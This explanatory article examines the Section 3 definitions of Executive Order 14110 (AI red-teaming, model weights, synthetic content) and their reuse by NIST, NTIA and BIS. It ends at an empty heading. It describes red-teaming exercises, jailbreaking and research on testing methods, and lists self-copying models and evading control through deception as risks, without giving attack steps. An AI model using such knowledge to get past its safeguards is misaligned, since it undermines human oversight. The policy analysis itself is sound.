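# The definitions in Section 3 of Executive Order 14110: AI red-teaming, model weights and synthetic content

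## What the order defined in October 2023

*Executive Order 14110* set US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) from 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed it, until President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most of the order consists of instructions to federal agencies, but Section 3 contains 33 lettered definitions, from "agency" to "watermarking". They include "AI red-teaming" (structured testing of an AI system for flaws), "model weight" (a number inside an AI model that helps determine its outputs) and "synthetic content" (information that algorithms have generated or significantly modified). The definitions no longer have force as part of the order, but they help in reading other documents in which federal agencies and legislators reused the wording.

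### Executive orders and their definitions

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the executive branch. It has legal effect only if Article II of the Constitution or a delegation from Congress gives the president the power to issue it, as Richards explained in the Congressional Research Service report *Executive Orders* (2021). A later president can generally revoke it.

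A definitions section sets out what certain words mean in the text around it. Courts normally give a term in a statute the meaning Congress assigned it, even if that differs from everyday speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* gives a whistleblower case as an example. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, defined a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who had reported suspected violations only to senior management sued under the act and lost at the Supreme Court, though most people would call him a whistleblower. According to Richards, courts also begin with the text when they interpret an executive order.

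Section 3 opens "For purposes of this order", so its definitions applied only to the order. A company that used "red-teaming" in another sense on its website broke no rule, and a state legislature writing an AI bill had no duty to adopt the order's terms. Another text could include the definitions only if its drafters copied them (restatement), changed their wording (adaptation) or referred to the document that contained them (cross-reference).

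Twelve of the 33 definitions in Section 3 rely on another document. Section 3(i) defines "critical infrastructure" only by cross-reference to the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Section 3(a) adapts a statutory definition of "agency" by excluding the independent regulatory agencies. Section 3(b) cites the U.S. Code's definition of "artificial intelligence" and also copies it, changing only punctuation and layout. The choice between copying and cross-referencing matters if a president later revokes the source, because copied words remain in the newer document, while a cross-reference points to a text no longer in force.

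Definitions impose no duties by themselves, and Section 4 supplied those:

- In 4.1, Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance, 270 days to produce guidelines for AI red-teaming tests.
- In 4.2, he told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies developing very capable AI models report who held the model weights, how they protected them and how the models had performed in red-team tests.
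- In 4.5, he asked the Secretary for a report on ways of authenticating, labeling and detecting synthetic content.
- In 4.6, he ordered a public consultation on powerful models whose weights are "widely available", and a report to the president afterwards.

### The terms underneath

The definitions of AI red-teaming, model weights and synthetic content depend on several others. Section 3(b) defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Section 3(c) defines an "AI model" as the part of an information system that implements AI and turns inputs into outputs by "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". Section 3(e) defines an "AI system" as any software, hardware, tool or the like that operates "in whole or in part using AI". For example, the language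 model behind a chatbot is an AI model, while the whole product, including its filters, search tool and user accounts, is an AI system. A car whose lane-keeping relies on AI is also an AI system.

The reporting duty in Section 4.2 and the consultation in Section 4.6 both concerned a much smaller class, the "dual-use foundation model" of Section 3(k). Such a model was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across a wide range of contexts. It generally used self-supervision, learning from the data itself without human labels, for example by predicting the next word. It also performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control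 through deception. A model that met these criteria stayed in the class even if its developer released it with technical safeguards.

### AI red-teaming

The phrase "red team" predates its use in AI. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from a research center at Georgetown University, traces its popularity in the United States to Cold War military simulations with a red enemy and a blue home side. Security professionals then adopted the phrase for people who try to get into a building or a computer network. NIST's glossary entry *red team* keeps that meaning, defining the team as an authorized group that imitates an adversary's attack "against an enterprise's security posture" to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. Under NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the defenders typically have to defend over a significant period in a realistic operational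 setting.

By the summer of 2023 people in AI were using "red-teaming" more loosely. That August the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in which thousands of people tried to prompt eight language models into unwanted behavior, such as asserting a wrong answer to a math problem or revealing a fake credit card number. Many probably needed no conventional hacking skills. CSET reported that some experts consider this kind of testing closer to stress-testing software than to traditional red-teaming.

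The looser usage had already appeared in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the nearest precursor of the order's vocabulary. The document contains voluntary pledges by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" for risks including biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and bias and discrimination. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights and to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated audio and images. The document does not formally define any of these terms.

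Section 3(d) of the order, issued in October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Nearly all the binding content is in those words. There must be a structured test of an AI system, and its aim must be to find flaws. A planned series of several hundred loan applications, identical except for the applicant's name, would count if the purpose is to find out whether an AI lending system discriminates. Idly typing rude questions into a chatbot probably wouldn't, because it lacks structure.

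The rest of the first sentence adds that the testing is "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". Because of the word "often", an exercise on a live product without the developer's help can still be AI red-teaming. The second sentence says the work is "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams' that adopt adversarial methods". This makes dedicated teams optional, along with adversarial methods, which were essential to red-teaming in the older sense. A cybersecurity red team works against the defenders in an operational environment, while the typical AI red team works with the system's developers in a controlled one.

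The flaws listed include "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviors, limitations, and risks from misuse of the system. Only some of these are security problems in the ordinary sense. The list begins with "such as", so it is open-ended, which is slightly at odds with the definition's opening verb, "means". The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) explains that in congressional drafting "means" marks a closed definition and "includes" an open one. The two are consistent if "means" limits the activity to structured testing for flaws in an AI system and "such as" leaves open which flaws the testers look for.

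Specialists noticed the definition's breadth at once. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* said the term could cover many kinds of tests, arguably including bug bounties and automated scanning, and warned against conflating them, since each has its own method. The day after the signing, a researcher at the institute Data & Society said in Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) that red teams are not equipped to settle the larger questions about bias in AI tools. Yet the definition has discriminatory outputs near the top of its list. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which counted eight mentions of red-teaming in the order, objected that the definition does not specify which risks such exercises can or should catch or how to organize them.

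This is accurate as a description of the text but only partly fair as a criticism. Biden gave the question of method to NIST in Section 4.1, so Section 3(d) only had to name the activity and could leave the standard for doing it well to the guidelines. There was also no settled practice to write down. More than a year after the signing, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found that what counts as AI red-teaming "remains fuzzy", because the people doing it were still working out its forms. The definition is weak when it is used outside the order without the guidelines, because a very modest test would satisfy a rule that required only "AI red-teaming" as 3(d) defines it.

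*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current efforts concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook the wider systems of software, users and institutions. This common criticism of the practice does not apply to the order's definition, because 3(d) covers testing of an AI *system*, which under 3(e) is nearly anything with AI in it. The narrower focus on how a model performed came from the reporting duty in 4.2.

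### Model weights

Most modern AI models are stored as very long lists of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve. Anyone who has all the weights and the comparatively short program that uses them can run the model. That is why the White House's fact sheet for the July pledges, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

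Section 3(u) defines a "model weight" as a "numerical parameter" inside an AI model that "helps determine" what the model produces from a given input. The word "numerical" excludes the program code and the training text. The term "AI model" is defined in 3(c), which in turn relies on the order's definition of AI. A parameter only has to help determine the outputs, so even one with a slight effect qualifies. Engineers often distinguish weights, which multiply an input, from biases, which are added afterwards, but 3(u) covers both. The definition has no minimum size and no mention of training, so a number that a programmer typed in by hand would also qualify.

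Take a lender that scores applicants with this formula:

score = 5 × (years of credit history) − 2 × (percentage of credit limit in use) − 40 × (missed payments)

Suppose a computer learned the coefficients 5, −2 and −40 from past loans. An applicant with 20 years of history, 10 percent of the credit limit in use and one missed payment scores 100 − 20 − 40 = 40. Changing the last coefficient to −60 lowers the score to 20, so that coefficient helps determine the output, as do the other two. If the formula counts as AI, it has three model weights.

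It is harder to say whether the three-parameter loan model counts as an AI model. It uses a statistical technique to turn inputs into outputs, which satisfies half of 3(c), and it makes a prediction that influences a real decision, as the first sentence of 3(b) requires. But AI systems under 3(b) also "perceive" environments, abstract those perceptions into models through automated analysis and use the models to formulate options. Taking in loan records could count as perceiving, and fitting the coefficients as automated analysis, though on that reading every fitted line would be AI. The text supports either reading. The answer made no difference under the order itself, because the duties about weights applied only to dual-use foundation models, which have at least tens of billions of parameters. A drafter who borrows 3(u) without that size requirement has to decide whether a model this simple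 is covered.

### Synthetic content

Section 3(ee) defines synthetic content very broadly, as "information, such as images, videos, audio clips, and text" that is "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI". Content can therefore qualify even if no AI was used. Section 3 does not define "algorithm", which usually means a step-by-step procedure and so covers almost everything a computer does. Read literally, the definition includes a bank statement compiled by a computer. The content does not have to look real, depict a person or mislead anyone. The July pledges were much narrower on this point. They concerned AI-generated audio and visual material, and excluded material that people can readily tell from reality.

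The definition of "generative AI" in 3(p) depends on the definition of "synthetic content" in 3(ee). It covers the class of models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" in order to produce "derived synthetic content". The output of a generative model is therefore synthetic content, but a great deal of synthetic content comes from software that doesn't use AI. Copying 3(p) without 3(ee) leaves "synthetic content" undefined.

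"Watermarking", in 3(gg), is narrower still. It means embedding information, typically hard to remove, into "outputs created by AI" so that people can verify the output's origin or authenticity. A hidden mark in an image generated by ordinary software would not be watermarking in this sense, although the image would be synthetic content. The drafters seem to have relied on Section 4 to keep the scope of "synthetic content" sensible. Section 4.5 opens by referring to "synthetic content produced by AI systems", a qualification that would be redundant if the definition already contained it.

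Content that software modifies without generating it counts as synthetic only if it has been "significantly" modified. Suppose a photographer sharpens a slightly blurred picture of a street with ordinary editing software. The program's algorithm compares each pixel with its neighbors and exaggerates the differences, so that edges stand out. The change might be significant if measured by the number of altered pixels, since a large share of them may have changed, but not if measured by what the picture shows, since the same people are standing in the same street. If the sharpening makes a car's license plate legible for the first time, a police officer might call the change significant when the photographer would not. Section 3 gives no measure of significance, whether by pixels, meaning or effect on the viewer. Most everyday photographs go through some processing of this sort, so whether they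 count as synthetic depends on how the word is read.

### "Widely available", which has no definition

Section 4.6 is titled "Soliciting Input on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights". Section 3 defines "dual-use foundation model" and "model weight" but not "widely available". The only guidance is an example in the first sentence of Section 4.6, "such as when they are publicly posted on the internet".

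The example covers weights that anyone can download, but it leaves other cases open. A developer might release weights only to researchers who apply and sign a license, or sell copies to a few hundred companies. Weights might also leak and circulate on file-sharing sites. "Such as" means that public posting is not the only way to qualify, but one example does not show how many people need access, or on what terms. The drafters did define availability in 3(f), where "commercially available information" covers personal data that someone sells, leases or licenses "to the general public or to governmental or non-governmental entities". They wrote nothing comparable for weights, perhaps because 4.6 only started a consultation and no company's obligations depended on the definition. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the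 consultation, published a definition in July 2024.

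## How NIST and NTIA reused the definitions

NIST and NTIA published most of their documents under the order in July 2024. None is binding, since NIST wrote voluntary guidance and NTIA wrote a report with recommendations. The agencies copied some of the Section 3 definitions in full and changed others, sometimes while still crediting the order for the wording.

### Red-teaming

NIST stayed closest to the order in its guidance on deliberate misuse of large models. The first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), restates both sentences of the red-teaming definition in its glossary. NIST released it on 26 July 2024, the deadline for the order's task of developing red-teaming guidelines, and listed it under that task. The second draft (2025) keeps both sentences and only shortens "Artificial Intelligence" to "AI".

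The July draft copies a definition of AI red-teaming that covers discriminatory outputs, but its guidance deals only with people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. It leaves bias and discrimination to other guidance.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024; NIST SP 800-218A) restated only the first sentence of the order's definition of AI red-teaming, which describes structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities. The second sentence, which mentions discriminatory outputs, contained only optional or illustrative details, so omitting it hardly changes what counts as red-teaming. NIST may have omitted it because the document covers only cybersecurity risk.

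Other cuts in the same glossary could matter more. Booth and colleagues dropped the second sentence of the order's definition of AI, which had made it doubtful whether a three-number loan-scoring formula was AI. Under the part they kept, a computer running the formula probably qualifies, because it makes a prediction that influences a real decision. They also restated the definition of "generative AI" but left out the definition of "synthetic content" that it relies on. Neither gap matters much to developers of large generative models, the guidance's main readers, but both could matter if a legislature copied the glossary into a general AI bill.

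NIST's Generative AI Profile, whose full title begins *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), adapts the definition instead. The profile supplements NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. In it, NIST calls AI red-teaming "an evolving practice" and describes exercises to identify "potential adverse behavior or outcomes" in a generative model or system, work out how they could occur and stress-test the safeguards. NIST keeps the controlled environment and the collaboration with developers, both still qualified by "often". It drops the word "structured", although it notes nearby that methods such as focus groups and surveys are often less structured than red-teaming. The passage ends with a stray closing quotation mark, which suggests that the wording began as a quotation.

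NIST then distinguishes four kinds of red-teaming by who does the work:

- **General public:** ordinary users, sometimes with instructions, try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. This can work better with large groups.
- **Expert:** specialists in a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity do the testing.
- **Combination:** experts and the public work together, for example when experts check or rewrite prompts that members of the public wrote. NIST suggests this where suitable specialists are hard to recruit.
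- **Human and AI:** a generative model does part of the attacking alongside a human team, which can cost less than using people alone.

The order's definition describes red-teaming as "most often" done by dedicated adversarial teams. The Profile treats ordinary users and dedicated teams equally as red-teamers, so it easily covers an event like the 2023 DEF CON contest. The Profile also distinguishes red-teaming from field testing, which simulates the conditions in which people will use a system. The order's definition doesn't make this distinction, so a field test designed to find flaws would satisfy it.

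### What a red-team test establishes

Three months after the signing, Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined the looseness of the order's definition in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They objected that it doesn't specify which risks to test for, which methods to use, who should take part, what resources they need or how they should report their findings. It also leaves open whether red-teaming alone is enough to judge a model safe. To find out what the term covered in practice, they studied public reports of six exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. They also analyzed public comments to NIST and held a workshop with experts.

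The six exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at DEF CON. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the case studies mention six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Some testers who were short of time kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untried. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of harmful behavior, and only one led to a full public dataset, which contains 38,961 attacks. All six found problematic behavior, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

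Feffer and colleagues sorted the papers by risk and by method. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt with risks whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt with outputs that the team considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private data, and the rest covered both kinds or neither. In 20 papers, people typed prompts by hand, and in 42 they worked with AI tools. Another 14 used automated searches that keep changing a prompt until something goes wrong, and 28 used attacks on a particular part of a model or its training. The team concluded that people in the field did not agree on the scope of red-teaming or the criteria for success. They wrote that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

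The case studies support this conclusion better than the survey does. The team searched for papers on "jailbreaking" (getting a model past its safeguards) as well as red-teaming, because it considered the techniques similar, so some of the variety it found comes from its search terms. The six cases were chosen from news stories and public reports and are not a representative sample either, but they are enough to show that "we red-teamed the model" could describe anything from half an hour of work to half a year. The team still saw some value in the practice, because in every case it revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

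Suppose a company gives five employees one afternoon to try to get its chatbot to write phishing emails. They fail, and the company announces that the chatbot has passed AI red-teaming. The exercise meets the order's definition because it is a structured attempt to find a vulnerability. The public learns very little from the announcement about whether a criminal with a month to try would also fail.

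NIST's drafters knew of the criticism, because the Generative AI Profile lists the paper among its references. The Profile's section on red-teaming addresses only a little of the criticism. NIST links the quality of the results to the testers' expertise and diversity, and advises organizations to analyze the results further before basing decisions on them, but the section doesn't set a measure of success.

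The misuse guidance goes much further. If the company followed NIST's January 2025 draft, it would define the phishing task in advance, choose a measure of success and recruit people capable of the task. It would compare their skills, resources and time with a real criminal's, and consider making up any shortfall with extra access or an easier task. It would also consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited online interface to the model's code and parameters. Afterwards it would document the goal, the team, the time and access allowed, and how far the testers got. These are largely the questions that Feffer and colleagues wanted testers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Such a record would show readers how little the afternoon's test had established.

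This answer covers only the misuse of dual-use foundation models, so it offers little help to someone testing a lending system for discrimination. NIST also changed its advice between drafts. The January 2025 draft added the measure of success but weakened other advice. In July 2024 NIST had told developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent" of them. In the January draft, independence was one of several factors in choosing a team. The July draft also listed canceling a deployment, along with modifying or delaying it, as a possible response to excessive risk. The corresponding passage of the January draft lists only modification and delay. The omission is notable because none of the six exercises had stopped a release.

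### Synthetic content

The order defines synthetic content as information "significantly modified or generated by algorithms", but some summaries replace "modified" with "altered". One example is *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, which probably took the word from NIST. The final version of NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (November 2024) has "altered" in both its summary and its glossary, in quotation marks and credited to the order. NIST's April 2024 draft contains the same misquotation.

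NIST's change from "modified" to "altered" makes almost no difference to the meaning. The two words mean the same thing in ordinary English when applied to a photograph, and both versions include the difficult word, "significantly". The misquotation may help trace where later drafters found their definition, since a text with "altered" probably took it from NIST or from somebody quoting NIST.

More importantly, NIST added a sentence after the April draft saying that the report mainly addresses content that AI systems generate or modify in a way that "meaningfully impacts their interpretation by humans". For the report's purposes, this fills the gap the order left around "significantly" by judging a change by its effect on the audience rather than by the number of pixels changed. If an AI tool sharpens a street photograph, the change probably counts if it makes a license plate legible, but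 probably not if it only makes the edges of the buildings crisper. Sharpening with non-AI software is outside the report's main concern either way. NIST presented this as a focus within the definition, so the definition's broad wording still stands.

The report's glossary defines authenticating content as establishing that it is authentic, "i.e., that it is not synthetic". This definition works only with the narrower sense of "synthetic", because under the order's literal wording a computer-compiled bank statement would be synthetic and so could not be authenticated.

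NIST again credited the order, but it changed the definition of "watermarking" more than that of "synthetic content". The order limited the term to AI outputs, while NIST applies it to content of any origin, including stock photographs with a visible mark across them and broadcasts with hidden ownership data. This is closer to the ordinary meaning, and it suits a report that also discusses how to mark genuine material.

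The report sorts the technical methods into two groups. Provenance data tracking records where content came from and what has happened to it since, either in a watermark within the content or in metadata attached to it. In synthetic content detection, software or a person checks content for such records or for other signs that AI made or changed it. Labeling presents the results to the audience. In the April draft, NIST distinguished direct disclosure, such as a caption or visible watermark, from indirect disclosure, such as a covert watermark that takes active effort to detect. The final report covers labeling more briefly and focuses mainly on how to show people provenance information in a useful way.

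An image generator, for example, can support provenance tracking by hiding a watermark in a picture's pixels and attaching signed metadata about its origin. If the metadata is missing by the time the picture reaches a social network, the network's software may still detect the watermark. The network then labels the picture "AI-generated". NIST warns that content can look legitimate by technical measures and still mislead when somebody takes it out of context.

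### Model weights and wide availability

NIST and NTIA had little reason to change the definition of "model weight". Booth and colleagues restated it exactly and advised developers to protect weights in the same secure storage as code. NTIA's *Glossary*, part of its July 2024 report, quotes the definition in the plural and adds examples. These include weights from intermediate checkpoints (saved partway through training) and from fine-tuned models (trained further for a particular use), both of which the order's wording already covered.

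Defining "widely available" was harder because the order had no definition to copy. In February 2024, NTIA asked the public what "open" and "widely available" should mean and received 332 comments. The definition it settled on in July covers dual-use foundation models whose weights "have been released openly to the public", whether by internet download or "other mechanisms".

This test depends on the manner of release, not on how many people obtain the weights. A model that anybody may download qualifies even if only ten people download it, while one that a developer sells under contract to 300 chosen companies does not. A model available only to researchers who apply and sign a license probably doesn't qualify either, since the developer can turn applicants away. If a thief posts stolen weights on a file-sharing site, anyone can obtain them, but it is unclear whether a thief can "release"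 a model in NTIA's sense. The danger would be much the same as after a deliberate release, because nobody can reliably recall the copies.

NTIA also uses "foundation model" as a synonym for "dual-use foundation model", though it acknowledges that AI specialists use the shorter term more broadly. An "open foundation model" in its report must therefore meet the order's criteria for size and danger. A freely downloadable model with seven billion weights is too small to qualify, even though many engineers would call it an open foundation model.

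NIST was less consistent with the terms "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model". The July 2024 misuse draft defines "foundation model" separately, without the dangerous capabilities, and credits the definition to the order, which doesn't define that term. In January 2025 NIST merged the two terms "for the purposes of these guidelines only". In a footnote to the Generative AI Profile, NIST quotes the order's definition of dual-use foundation models but stops just before the dangerous capabilities, so the quoted part describes any large, general model.

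In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA weighed restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It concluded that the government should not restrict their wide availability "at this time". Officials should instead collect evidence, evaluate it and act on specific risks, while keeping the option of restricting certain classes of weights later. NTIA's definition covers only models that could pose a serious risk, so the agency was recommending that even those models' weights stay unrestricted for now.

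### The documents after the order

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instructions behind these documents, but the documents were never binding. NIST still publishes the Generative AI Profile, SP 800-218A and the synthetic content report as voluntary guidance. Booth and colleagues cite a 2014 information security law as NIST's authority for SP 800-218A, so the order was never that document's only basis. Its glossary remains usable because it restates the definitions instead of referring readers to the order.

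NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. The most detailed federal guidance on what a red-team test should establish is therefore still a draft. NTIA's report contains the agency's 2024 recommendations, which do not bind the present administration.

The term "red-teaming" was already spreading beyond federal documents, and it has outlasted the order. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes it as having "taken on a life of its own" in industry, regulation and public debate. In November 2025, ten months after the order was revoked, NIST (2025) reported on ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation of AI systems that combined model testing, red teaming and field testing. This use of the term is narrower than the order's definition, which could have covered all three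 kinds of testing.

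## How Commerce wrote the definitions into rules, and what revocation undid

NIST and NTIA could only advise. Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs export controls and industry surveys, and it could issue rules that bound companies. In 2024 BIS proposed two rules under the order, one on cloud computing and one on company reports, and in January 2025 it issued export controls on model weights. Only the export controls took legal effect, and BIS never enforced them.

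### The reporting duty and the 2024 survey

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed that they intended to. The reports had to cover training plans, the security around training, and details of model weights and red-team tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

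Nobody can test a model before it exists, so it is hard to tell in advance whether it will be a dual-use foundation model. The order therefore set thresholds to use until Commerce set its own. The reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

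BIS met the 90-day deadline two days early, on 26 January 2024, by issuing a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It later described the survey in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal of rules and notices. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to check that industry can support national defense.

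### The cloud-customer proposal

Three days later the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing power over the internet. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required these companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell Commerce when such a customer trained a large AI model that might be useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity".

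That category of model comes from section 4.2(c) of the order, and Section 3 doesn't define it. BIS wrote a definition so broad that it could capture every sufficiently large model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. It set no size threshold. The Secretary would set the technical conditions later in binding interpretive rules and update them as the technology advanced, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*.

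### The reporting rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed to make the survey a recurring requirement. Each quarter, companies and individuals covered by the rule would email BIS about any large training run or computing cluster, including those planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer BIS's follow-up questions. Anyone whose large projects had ended would have to confirm each quarter, for seven more quarters, that they had nothing to report before the requirement ended.

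BIS restated both sentences of the order's red-teaming definition, changing only the start of the second from "Artificial Intelligence red-teaming" to "In the context of AI, red-teaming". It also restated the definitions of "AI model", "AI system" and "dual-use foundation model", and defined AI itself by cross-reference to the U.S. Code. If the rule had become final, all these definitions would have kept their meaning after a president revoked the order.

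BIS wrote its own definition of model weights, as "the numerical parameters used in the layers of a neural network". A neural network passes data through successive layers of simple calculations, each working on the results of the one before. Today's large language models are neural networks, but many other AI models, such as decision trees, are not. A decision tree might sort loan applicants by checking first whether their income is below $30,000 and then whether they have missed a payment. If a computer set the $30,000 threshold using data on past loans, the threshold is a model weight under the order, because it is a numerical parameter that helps determine the output. It isn't one under BIS's definition, because a decision tree has no neural network layers. The coefficients in the three-number loan-scoring formula probably fall outside BIS's definition too, although a mathematician could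 object that such a formula is a neural network with one neuron.

The narrower wording would have made little difference to the reports, since models trained with close to 10^26 operations are neural networks. It could matter if a legislature copied the wording into a law on credit scoring or hiring, where simpler models are common.

The definition of "dual-use foundation model" also did less work in the proposal than its prominence suggests. BIS explained that it intended the duty for such models, but the regulation's own trigger was "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. A common estimate of the operations in a training run, which BIS itself used in a later rule, is

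operations = 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of data points)

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. Its developer would have had nothing to report, even if the model were good at designing weapons and met every part of the dual-use definition. Training a weather model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion data points would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, so its developer would have had to notify BIS even if the model were harmless. The dual-use definition would have applied only afterwards, when BIS sent its questions. Most of these would have concerned "dual-use foundation models", and the weather company could presumably have replied that it had none.

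BIS also left NIST's guidance out of its question on red-teaming. Under the order, companies were to report the results of red-team testing "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until that guidance existed, they were to report any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves. In the proposed regulation, BIS asked only for results in "relevant AI red-team testing". It mentioned the four dangers in its explanation of the rule but not in the regulation itself. BIS may have dropped the reference to NIST because NIST's misuse guidance was still a draft that September.

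Without the reference, the definition of red-teaming was the only standard for the tests, and five employees could meet it in an afternoon. BIS could have fixed this in its questionnaires, because the regulation allowed it to ask about more than the listed topics. But companies reading the proposal could not tell how thorough their tests had to be.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. It also said the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use".

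In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that computing-power thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. The first point is sound, and BIS partly conceded it four months later, when it called computing power "a reasonable proxy" for performance but promised to consider better measures. The second point was weaker, because BIS then knew of no model with openly released weights that had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Still, BIS defined "company" to include academic institutions and research centers, so a nonprofit project that later exceeded the threshold would have had to report like any other developer.

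### Export controls on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went beyond reporting in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. This was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, and exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

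Much of the rule concerned advanced chips, but BIS also added entry 4E091 to its list of controlled items, covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers have not published the weights. Sending such weights to any other country would have required a license, which BIS would have refused by default except for 18 partner destinations, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in the United States or those destinations could have used an exemption if they met security conditions. BIS reasoned that anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and that a single stolen copy can spread around the world. It put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, where the customer never receives the weights.

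In its explanation of the rule BIS quoted the order's definition of a model weight. In the entry itself, which was the part with legal force, it wrote a different one. The entry controlled "parameters", meaning "any value learned during training", and BIS noted that these are also known as model weights. The order had asked what a number does, whereas the entry asked where it came from. Leaving the size thresholds aside, the wordings give different answers for some quite ordinary numbers:

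| Number | Order, section 3(u) | BIS proposal, September 2024 | Entry 4E091, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight or bias that a neural network learned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling factor that an engineer fixed in a network's layer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Income threshold that a decision tree learned | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coefficient that a programmer typed into a scoring formula | Yes, if the formula counts as AI | Probably not | No |

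The entry's wording best suits its purpose, because BIS wanted to control the expensive product of training, which doesn't include numbers an engineer chose by hand.

The count of operations was more complicated than in the September proposal. It included later fine-tuning and sometimes the training of other models. If unpublished text written by a closed model accounted for more than a tenth of a new model's training, the developer had to add the operations used to train the closed model. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a new model, and a fifth of that training used such text from a closed model that had taken 7 × 10^25 operations to train. The total would be at least 1.3 × 10^26, and the new model would be subject to control.

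### "Published" and "widely available"

BIS exempted weights that were "published", a term from Section 734.7(a) of the general export regulations. It covers technology and software that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance on an open website. This test usually gives the same result as NTIA's test of open release to the public. Both include weights that anybody may download and share, and exclude weights sold under a confidential contract.

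If a developer's license lets anyone download a model but forbids them to pass on copies, the developer has arguably released the weights openly to the public, as NTIA's definition requires. However, the ban on sharing might still prevent the weights from being "published".

Under section 4.6 of the order, the public availability of a powerful model's weights was a reason for the government to look into the model, but under the Diffusion rule it exempted the model from the controls. BIS cited NTIA's report and judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now. On paper, a developer that couldn't get a license to send its weights to one foreign customer could have posted them online for everyone.

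BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable published model, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. Each stronger open release could therefore have exempted more closed models.

BIS also exempted some adapted versions of published models, but it gave inconsistent limits. Under the entry, an adapted model became controlled if its extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the figure for matching the best published model, whichever was higher. BIS's explanation gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25. A company that used 2.2 × 10^25 operations could therefore have been exempt under the entry but not under the explanation. The entry would have prevailed because it was the regulation itself.

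### Revocation and the fate of each rule

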